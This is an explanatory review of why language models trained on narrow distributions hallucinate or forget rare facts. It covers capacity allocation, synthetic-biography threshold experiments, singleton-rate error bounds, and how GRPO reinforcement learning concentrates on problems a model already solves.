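# How models trained on a narrow range of tasks fail outside it, and whether user feedback can correct their hallucinations

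## What training distributions, forgetting and hallucination are

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next *token* is, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and computing again. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the model's weights, which are set during training. A model's *training distribution* is the mix of inputs it trains on, including how frequent each kind is. These mixes are very uneven. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the code-hosting site GitHub listed 684,596 projects tagged with the programming language Python and 125 tagged with Whitespace, an obscure one.

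A model trained mostly on some kinds of input gets better at those. It can fail to learn others, or get worse at them, and it often responds to them with a fluent wrong answer when "I don't know" would have been better. The two main questions are why narrow training causes these errors and whether feedback can turn them into correct answers, or at least into "I don't know". The most important kind of feedback here is *negative feedback*, which is any sign from a user that an answer was wrong or unsatisfactory, from a thumbs-down to a written correction.

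One possible answer to the first question is that training concentrates a model's *capacity*, the amount of information a model of its size can store about its data, on inputs that earn high reward and leaves too little for other inputs. This hypothesis combines parts that researchers have measured separately, in different stages of training.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Most companies keep this data secret, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely web text, code and academic papers, then on a further 100 billion tokens to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. The optimiser adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next.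 Nobody labels the sentences true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model gets examples of fluent language but none marked as wrong. The result is a base model, whose output roughly follows the distribution of the text it trained on.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the training on example questions with example answers, often with the reasoning written out. The model still learns to make the next token more probable, but the tokens now come from answers it is meant to reproduce. The datasets are much smaller than those used in earlier training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives 939,000 examples for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. SFT quickly changes the form of the model's responses. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) makes a few passes over a small sample just to get a model to follow a set format before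 the next stage.

That next stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model produces answers, something scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The older form, RL from human feedback, takes its scores from a second model that has learned human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a version that replaces the second model with a program. The program computes a *verifiable reward*, which is a score based on checking the answer, as in mathematics or code. The training set contains problems with known answers (29,900 samples for OLMo 2) but no worked solutions. The model writes its own solutions, which are therefore *on-policy data*, meaning training answers from the current version of the model. Training does not directly change the probability of an answer that the model never writes.

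*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) writes the reward for a response $y$ to a question $q$ with known answer $a$ as

$$R = v(y,a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid q)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the check, typically 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise; $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before RL began. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution over answers has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the fixed copy gives each with probability 0.5. If RL raises A to 0.9, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. (Swapping the two distributions would give 0.51, so the order matters.) If the fixed copy had given A only 1% of the time, the same rise to 0.9 would produce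 a divergence of about 3.8, roughly ten times as much. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty would then be 0.38. Raising A would still increase the objective if A is correct, but the penalty is largest for answers the fixed copy almost never gave.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. It helps distinguish whether a model can ever solve a problem from how often it does. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) estimates it by drawing $n$ answers to each problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ over all problems. If 2 of 10 answers to one problem are right, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, about 0.78. The paper's coding model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. A model's *coverage* is the set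 of problems it can solve at least once in many attempts. Training can raise pass@1 without adding to coverage, by making the model succeed more often on problems it already solved occasionally.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. The term covers very different situations, and three questions help distinguish them.

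Writing a Whitespace program that reads two integers and prints their sum is a new kind of task for a language model. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks carry meaning. Sharma and Chopra gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 problems, with additions like this among the easiest. The top models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, with the documentation in the prompt, the best score was 11.2%. No model solved any problem in Whitespace under any of five prompting methods, three of which allowed up to five rounds of revision. Rarity doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and repository counts are only a proxy for the models' training data. The scores also don't represent a current limit. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming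 Languages* (2026) tested coding agents on four of the five languages and found that they adapted by writing programs that produce other programs, which is called metaprogramming.

"What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" is a familiar kind of question about a rarely seen fact. Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put the question to the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times, asking it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July in the day-first format the prompt specified, or 7 March if read month first), 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Large models have seen many birthdays in training, so they can handle this form of question, but they may lack this particular date and can't derive it from the others.

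No one can answer the question "What did Cleopatra eat on the morning of her tenth birthday?" because no record exists. Neither a larger model nor a better search would find the answer, so the only good response is to say that nobody knows. Questions that are ambiguous or leave out something the answer depends on belong in the same group. The Whitespace and Kalai questions are different because they have correct answers, which a better model might give.

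### Hallucination and abstention

A *hallucination* is a plausible, confidently stated answer that is false or unsupported. Kalai and colleagues distinguish hallucinations that contradict the prompt from those that contradict the training data or the outside world. Their example of the first kind is DeepSeek-V3's count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which was 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, although the word has only one. The three birthdays are examples of the second kind. Definitions vary, so hallucination rates from different papers are often not comparable. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts any answer that differs from the dataset's own as a hallucination, however unsure the model was.

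*Abstention* is saying "I don't know", or declining to answer for lack of knowledge or information. Some papers call it refusal. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses "abstention" more broadly to include refusals to avoid harm, which involve separate problems. It also covers partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then guesses.

With abstention allowed, a factual question has three outcomes, and accuracy alone hides most of the difference between models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported these figures for two of its 2025 models:

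| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the newer model, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, the newer model got about 46% right and o4-mini about 24%. According to OpenAI, models guess because most tests reward it.

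### Three causes of a wrong answer

When a model gives the wrong date for Kalai's birthday, the answer alone doesn't show why. The model may never have learned the date, may have learned it and then forgotten it, or may still have it stored but fail to produce it.

The simplest case is a fact the model never learned. A question that needs knowledge the pretrained model does not have is an *unfamiliar input*. Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some hallucination is unavoidable after pretraining for arbitrary facts, which cannot be inferred from patterns in the data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the base model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Their argument does not show that errors are unavoidable on facts that appear several times, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. The remedy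 is to supply the fact through more data, a larger model or a document to look it up in. If the fact cannot be supplied, the model should abstain.

A model loses a fact through *interference*, a change in its behaviour on one input caused by an update made for another. Some interference is normal because all inputs share the same weights. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on something new. The usual precaution is *replay*, which mixes earlier data, or similar data, into the later training. Apparent losses need careful interpretation, because *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that recall of old facts can collapse and then partly return without any further training on them.

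The remaining cause, failing to recall a fact the model has stored, is common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and let it continue. To see whether the model could recall the fact, they asked questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly, and 11–12% even with *thinking* (writing out intermediate text before the answer).

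The pattern was clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited. So a rarely seen fact is not necessarily an unfamiliar input. I would not extend this to Kalai's birthday, though, because a fact with a Wikipedia page is already fairly prominent, and small models do fail to store many facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the same facts.

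The right remedy for facts in this state is better retrieval rather than more data. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the thinking-optimised models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues tried steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards correct answers. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors where the model had the knowledge and less than 8% of those where it did not.

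Sorting errors by cause is hard. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) samples five answers to a question and concludes that the model doesn't know the answer if none are correct, is unsure if one to three are, and knows it if four or five are. But *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model's internal scoring ranks the right answer perfectly, yet the model is very unlikely to produce it even once over repeated samples. Getting all five wrong is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer, and pass@k can understate what a model has stored. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) rephrases the question instead, separating errors that an equivalent phrasing corrects from errors that recur under every phrasing. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing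 on overall scores, but individual answers could still have changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Testing only the finished model cannot show that it has forgotten a fact it once knew. This requires an earlier version to compare with, which is one reason fully open models such as Olmo 3 are useful.

How much a user's complaint can help also depends on the cause of the hallucination. Suppose a model gives the wrong birthday and the user replies "That's wrong" without giving the right one. If the model still has the right date, the complaint might prompt another attempt that finds it. If the model never learned the date, the complaint rules out only one day of the year, so the user has to supply the date or the model has to abstain.

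## How limited capacity is divided between common and rare inputs

A model may never have learned Kalai's birthday because it had no room to store it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses earlier experiments to estimate that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold between 1.75 and 3.5 gigabytes of facts, but the same weights also have to hold grammar, reasoning skills and everything else in the training data.

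### The allocation rule

Pretraining minimises the *loss*. The loss on a token is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and one given probability 1 has a loss of zero.

Suppose a fact has $2^b$ equally likely answers. If the model hasn't stored the fact, it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the answers, which costs $b$ bits each time the fact comes up. Storing the answer uses $b$ bits of capacity and reduces the cost to zero. If the fact comes up in a fraction $f$ of the training data, storing it lowers the average loss by $fb$, so the saving per bit of capacity is

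$$\frac{f\,b}{b} = f$$

The $b$ cancels because a fact that takes more bits to store, such as a date of birth compared with a country of birth, also saves more bits each time it appears. Only frequency matters, so an optimal learner would therefore store the most frequent facts first until its capacity runs out. This is the solution to the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag that has a weight limit by first taking the items with the most value per unit of weight.

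As an example, take 10,000 facts of equal size, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, and a model with room for 1,000. The share of all questions that the stored facts answer is

$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{1000} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{10000} 1/r} \approx \frac{7.49}{9.79} \approx 0.76$$

So the model can answer about 76% of questions with 10% of the facts stored. It stores the 1,000th most common fact but not the 1,001st, even though the 1,000th is only 0.1% more frequent. Extra capacity has diminishing returns. Room for another 1,000 facts would raise the share of questions answered to about 84%, and answering every question would take ten times the original capacity.

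The 76% accuracy holds only if people ask about facts as often as the training data mentions them. If they asked about all 10,000 facts equally often, the same model would be right 10% of the time. A distribution shift alone can therefore make a model look much worse.

Real frequencies have this general shape. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the full training data of an OLMo model, and found a few names with very many mentions and many with few. But the rule also assumes that facts are independent and that training finds the best possible allocation, which is a strong assumption.

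### A test with synthetic biographies

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested how models divide capacity between facts and ordinary web text. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These attributes were chosen at random, so a model had to memorise each one. They trained models from scratch on a mix of the biographies and educational web pages. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

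A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies had close to zero accuracy when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training mix. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model had near-zero accuracy up to a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share. The two thresholds are not directly comparable because the larger model had 1.28 million biographies to learn, so each one appeared a quarter as often at the same share. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

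To test whether more training would help, Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' share at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times as many as before. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. As they lowered the share, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy at first grew in proportion to one over the share. Below about 40%, it grew exponentially or faster. The results don't show whether a model below the threshold could never learn the biographies or would just need an impractical amount of training.

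Gu and colleagues also added examples of calculating the slope between two points to a mathematics dataset. Models again went abruptly from failing to succeeding as the examples became more common or the model became larger. The effect therefore applies to a simple skill as well as to lists of facts, though calculating slopes is much narrower than mathematical reasoning in general.

### Why there is a threshold

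The explanation is the knapsack argument applied to two kinds of data. Web text has diminishing returns. A small amount of capacity captures common words and grammar, which lowers the loss a lot, and each further bit lowers it less. The biographies have constant returns until all of them are stored, because each fact is equally frequent. Capacity should therefore go to web text until another bit used there lowers the loss less than a bit used for the biographies.

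Gu and colleagues assume that the best achievable loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, which fits how loss usually changes with model size. Let $r$ be the biographies' share of the mix and $p$ the frequency of each fact within them. The biographies become worth storing when

$$r\,p > (1-r)\,\alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The left side of the inequality is the value of a bit used for a biography, and the right side is the value of a bit used for web text. All the biographies have the same value, so they cross the threshold together. The inequality depends on how frequent a fact is relative to everything else competing for space, not on the number of exposures, which is why 3,000 repetitions didn't help. A model can drop the biographies even when it has enough capacity to hold all of them, because the web text is a better use of that capacity.

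For a small share $r$, the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact follows a power law in model size:

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

To check this, Gu and colleagues made some biographies much more frequent than others and looked for the frequency at which each model's accuracy fell below 80%. They used the loss on web text to estimate $\alpha$ at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152, which means that doubling a model's size lets it learn facts that are about 2.2 times rarer.

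In real data, facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so they don't all cross the threshold at once. Gu and colleagues looked for the same relationship in three families of published models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2) using PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities of varying popularity. They couldn't count how often each fact appeared in pretraining, so they used Wikipedia page views as a substitute. The popularity a fact needed to cross the threshold generally fell as a power law with model size, at a rate that differed between families. Page views are a reasonable but imprecise substitute. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the correlation between page views and the probability a model gives to an entity's name averaged 0.70 over 22 models and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85.

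### Two ways to get rare facts over the threshold

Raising the biographies' share to 30% harmed the 410-million-parameter model's general performance by more than Gu and colleagues considered acceptable, and the model still learned almost none of the biographies. The researchers tried two ways of making each fact more frequent without increasing the biographies' share.

One remedy was to discard some of the biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept a random quarter of them, accuracy rose from near zero to 23.5%. It reached 37.5% when they kept half and 39.8% when they kept 56.25%. At 62.5%, each biography was too rare again, and accuracy fell back to near zero. The model can't learn the people left out, so this only makes sense if it would otherwise learn nobody.

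The other was to add shorter versions. For a set of real Wikipedia biographies, Gu and colleagues compressed the name, birth date and occupation into a single line. A line uses fewer tokens than a paragraph, so the facts can appear more often in the same share of the mix. Adding lines worth 10% of the original biographies' tokens increased the number of facts learned fourfold, and adding 30% increased it twentyfold. This discards nothing, but someone has to choose in advance which details to compress.

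### Feature capacity in toy networks

Older research studies a similar question inside a network. A layer represents an input as a list of numbers, whose length is the layer's dimension. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", which the layer represents as a direction in the space of such lists. When there are more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. As a result, a feature can partly register when only an overlapping one is present.

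Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, defined the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where $w_i$ is its direction. If no other feature overlaps it, $C_i$ is 1. Two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each, and a feature that the layer ignores has 0. The total can't exceed the number of dimensions. This is a different quantity from capacity in bits, but the allocation follows the same logic: at the optimum, a little more capacity is worth the same to every feature that shares a dimension. Features that are worth more than this even with a full dimension keep one to themselves, and features that are worth less even at zero get nothing.

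In the toy model, the cut-offs depend on a feature's importance $v$ (its weight in the correct output) and its kurtosis $k$, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. When $k$ is above 3, features with importance above a threshold $\lambda$ each get a full dimension, those below $2\lambda/(k-1)$ are ignored, and those in between share dimensions. With $k = 9$, for example, features with importance between $\lambda/4$ and $\lambda$ share dimensions. When $k$ is 3 or less, every feature gets either a full dimension or nothing.

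Rare features seldom occur together, so they can share space with little interference. A network can therefore represent some middling features imperfectly instead of dropping them, which makes the allocation rule for facts less strict.

This may not apply to real models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that feature capacity describes only how directions overlap, not how accurately a network can read a feature back or whether later layers use it. The toy results also depend on independent features with known directions, but researchers have to estimate the features in a trained language model.

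Whether a network with limited capacity drops some inputs or does slightly worse on all of them also depends on the loss used in training. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in which a layer of 50 neurons had to compute a simple function of each of 100 inputs. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and dropped the rest. When training penalised large errors more heavily, it handled all of them with similar, moderate errors. Language models train on neither of these losses, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would drop some inputs or spread the error across all of them.

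*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real models with up to 30 billion parameters. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the same text in independently trained models. The number of these shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, so doubling the total gave about 40% to 60% more shared neurons. The shared neurons in larger models also responded to a narrower range of text, while most other neurons still responded to a mix of text.

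A capacity-allocation model would predict this if the most important features get their own neurons and the rest remain in superposition. But Dravid and colleagues assumed how importance is distributed across features, and they didn't test whether models make more errors on inputs whose features are mixed. Their results fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations.

### Facts that appear once or not at all

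A larger model could have learned the synthetic biographies, but not a birthday missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues show how many errors to expect from such gaps, even with unlimited capacity and error-free data.

They consider questions whose answers are random and independent, like birthdays. Among $N$ training examples, let the *singleton rate* $\mathrm{sr}$ be the fraction whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". The probability that the trained model gives a wrong answer is then, with at least 99% probability,

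$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. The term with $N$ allows for chance in which examples the training data includes. If the singleton rate is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, the bound with 100 million examples is $0.2 - 0.005 - 0.015$, or about 18%. With one million examples, it falls to about 8% because the allowance for chance is much larger.

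The facts a model has seen can predict its errors, even though a large enough model could memorise them all, because they help estimate how much it has not seen. Alan Turing showed that if someone draws repeatedly from a large collection, the fraction of draws that have appeared exactly once estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new. When many birthdays appear only once in the training data, there are probably many others that people will ask about and that appear nowhere, and the errors come mainly from those.

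Kalai and colleagues also give an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{err} \le \frac{m}{m+1}\,\mathrm{sr} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

They show that an efficient algorithm can achieve this with $\delta = 0$. (If $m$ varies between questions, the lower bound uses its smallest value and the upper bound its largest.) The error rate is close to what a model would get by memorising every birthday in the data and guessing one of 365 dates for the rest. So the singleton rate is a minimum error rate that such a model can roughly achieve.

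The $\delta$ in the lower bound measures miscalibration. If the answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability make up 60% of the training data but 70% of the model's output, $\delta$ is 0.1. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. A model that responds "I don't know" to everything never makes an error, but it has a large $\delta$ unless the training data is also mostly "I don't know". The theorem is therefore about base models, and it doesn't prevent later training from teaching a model to abstain.

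The theorem also assumes that users' questions have the same distribution as those in the training data. If questions about obscure people are more common among users than in the training data, the error rate could be considerably higher.

### Rare facts in large models

Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Some of the hardest ask for the year a little-known institution was founded, or for a rarely cited computer scientist's research area and one real piece of their work. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of model size ($R^2 = 0.91$).

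Newer models did not do measurably better than older models of the same size, although small models have been catching up quickly on reasoning tests. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41), as expected if storage is the limit.

The straight line calls for some caution, for two reasons. Li discarded questions that a less capable reference model got right and a more capable one got wrong, which removes some of the cases that would not have fit the trend. The score also counts only correct answers, so it can't distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it has stored but fails to recall.

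The largest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts, so a lack of space can't be their main problem on facts like these. Rarity affected their recall much more than their storage. Larger models reliably stored more facts, but those facts were not necessarily easier to recall.

The two studies are compatible if the threshold for the largest models lies below the frequency of the typical Wikipedia fact. Li's hardest questions are about rarer facts. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably identify the field and a piece of work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. But Calderon's results show that the allocation rule is incomplete. Under the rule, a fact is either stored or dropped, but frequency also seems to affect how easily a model can retrieve what it has stored.

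Small models seem to fit the rule better. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident wrong answers and ranked every token by the probability the model gave it. For common facts, the first token of the right answer typically ranked fifth or sixth. For rare facts, its median rank was 16 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 42 in Mistral-7B. In Mistral-7B it fell outside the top 100 in about a third of cases, so there was often little sign that the model had the fact. However, the test didn't include Calderon's check for storage, so a model that ranked the right token low could have stored the fact but failed to recall it.

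Rarity also changes the kind of errors models make. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped questions by the popularity of their subject. Among the least popular subjects, 5% of answers were correct and 94% were hallucinations that didn't draw on anything the model knew about the subject. Among the most popular, 52% were correct and 34% were such hallucinations, but wrong answers based on real associations with the subject rose from 1% to 14%. Knowing a lot about a subject can lead a model to a plausible wrong answer, and those errors can't be detected from the subject's popularity.

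A model can produce fewer facts about rare entities without becoming less accurate. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared what models produced about 600 entities with reference facts. It measured each entity's popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about it. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the reference facts for the least popular group and 47% for the most popular, but 69% of its statements about the least popular group were correct, compared with 62% for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 was less complete and less accurate on unpopular entities. Llama 4 Scout produced about 9% of the facts at every level of popularity. GPT-5.4's pattern is closer to what users should want, because omitting an obscure fact does less harm than inventing one.

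### Frequency is not reward

These results all concern how often inputs appear in pretraining, and none shows that a model concentrates its capacity on inputs that earn high reward. Gu and colleagues varied the mix of pretraining text, and the theorem of Kalai and colleagues is about how often facts appear in that text. The studies of rare facts mostly tested models after all their training, without varying the reward.

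Part of the argument could also apply to reward. The allocation rule applies whenever some inputs have more weight in the objective than others, and frequency is one source of that weight. If reward were another, an optimal learner with no spare capacity would favour highly rewarded inputs just as it favours common ones.

But RL begins after pretraining has determined what the model stores, and it uses far less data. A pass-or-fail check also provides at most one bit of information per answer, so RL adds little new information that could displace old facts. It can still narrow what a model does by changing the probabilities of answers the model already produces.

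To test the capacity explanation directly, researchers would need to start from the same pretrained model, vary which inputs are rewarded, and check whether facts about the other inputs are still stored. If the model can still supply a fact when completing the passage it came from, but no longer gives it when asked, that would suggest a change in recall rather than a shortage of capacity.

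## How reinforcement learning favours problems the model already solves

In RL with verifiable rewards, a model trains only on answers it has generated itself, so how much it can learn from a problem depends on how often it already solves that problem.

### One update, step by step

A common algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8. A program scores each one, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

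$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $A_i$ is the answer's *advantage*. GRPO adjusts the weights to make the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. All the tokens in an answer share one advantage, so training also reinforces a mistaken step if the final answer happens to be right.

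If all 8 answers are wrong, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 8 are right. Only a mixed group changes the weights. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 50% | 99% |
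| 90% | 57% |
| 98% | 15% |

When GRPO samples eight attempts per group, a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts gives a training signal in about one group in 125. Problems it almost always solves rarely give a signal either, so GRPO favours those it solves some of the time.

*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in small Qwen models trained with RL on high-school mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved most on training problems it had solved about 40% of the time before RL, where its success rate rose by 45 percentage points. On new problems, it improved most on those it had solved about 60% of the time, gaining about 35 points. Of the problems it had failed in all 64 attempts before RL, it started to solve only two from the training set and none of the new ones.

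Dividing by $s$ partly offsets the disadvantage of hard problems. In a group of 8, a single correct answer has an advantage of 2.65, while each correct answer has an advantage of 1 when half the group is correct. Without the division, the figures would be 0.875 and 0.5. But hard problems still produce few groups with both correct and incorrect answers. The positive advantages in a group add up, on average, to about 9 times as much for a problem with a 50% success rate as for one with a 2% success rate. Without the division, the ratio would be about 13.

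A model can learn from rare successes if training returns to the same problem often enough. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems and raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28%. The model did not improve on 293 other hard problems or on a held-out set.

Some reward schemes provide a training signal even when every answer is wrong. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the requested format and −1 for any other answer. A group of wrong answers can then change the model's weights, but the model learns only how to format an answer.

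### How training on one problem affects others

Interference also occurs between the problems in RL training. Suppose the model trains on answer $y$ to problem $x$. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the effect on the probability of answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ as

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, K\, A(x,y)$$

$$K = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x')$$

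Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how the log-probability of an answer changes when each weight changes slightly. The dot product $K$ of the two gradients is positive if the same weight changes make both answers more likely, and negative if changes that make one answer more likely make the other less likely.

A correct answer can therefore become less likely when training rewards an answer that conflicts with it ($A$ positive, $K$ negative) or penalises a wrong answer that resembles it ($A$ negative, $K$ positive). Nguyen and colleagues call this *negative interference*.

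Calculating $K$ for a model with billions of weights requires too much computation, so the researchers measured its effects. Before training, they had the base model write four solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems. They then ran GRPO for 500 steps and tracked how the updates changed the probabilities of those solutions. The average effect on the correct solutions became increasingly negative.

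Over the same run, average pass@1 on four mathematics tests rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps, so the trained model solved fewer of the problems than the base model when each had 256 attempts.

A model that gives the base model's solutions a lower probability may still be able to solve those problems, because it may have switched to other correct solutions. Pass@128 fell more between checkpoints with more negative interference, which is better evidence that the model lost the ability to solve some problems, though it is still only a correlation.

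### The winner-take-all effect

RL also tends to concentrate on one of several correct answers to the same problem. Suppose two answers are correct, with probabilities $\pi_1 > \pi_2$, and all others are wrong. In the simplest case, where the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, the equations of Nguyen and colleagues imply that an average training step changes the ratio between the two by

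$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \eta\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - \pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1 and $\eta$ is 1, the first answer goes from 3 times as likely as the second to about 3.4 times. This ratio keeps growing until the model no longer gives wrong answers, because the model samples the more likely answer more often and so reinforces it more often. Nguyen and colleagues checked this in a toy problem with 50 possible answers, two of them correct. RL concentrated probability on the more likely of the two. The SFT objective, which directly raises the log-probability of both, made them equally likely after ten steps.

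Penalising wrong answers doesn't reliably help the rarer solution either. When training makes one wrong answer less likely, most of the probability it loses goes to the answer that is already most likely, even if that answer is also wrong.

Schaul and colleagues described a winner-take-all effect across situations in *Ray interference* (2019), a paper about why learning in deep RL stalls. They demonstrated it in contextual bandits, simple tasks in which a learner sees a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward. The learner became very good in some situations while getting worse in others. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the same effect occurs in language models. Problems that the model solves more often provide most of the training signal. Training on them interferes with other problems, which the model then solves less often, so those problems provide even less signal. With GRPO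 this loop has a limit, because a problem that the model always solves also stops providing a signal. But by then, training on it may already have made other problems harder to solve.

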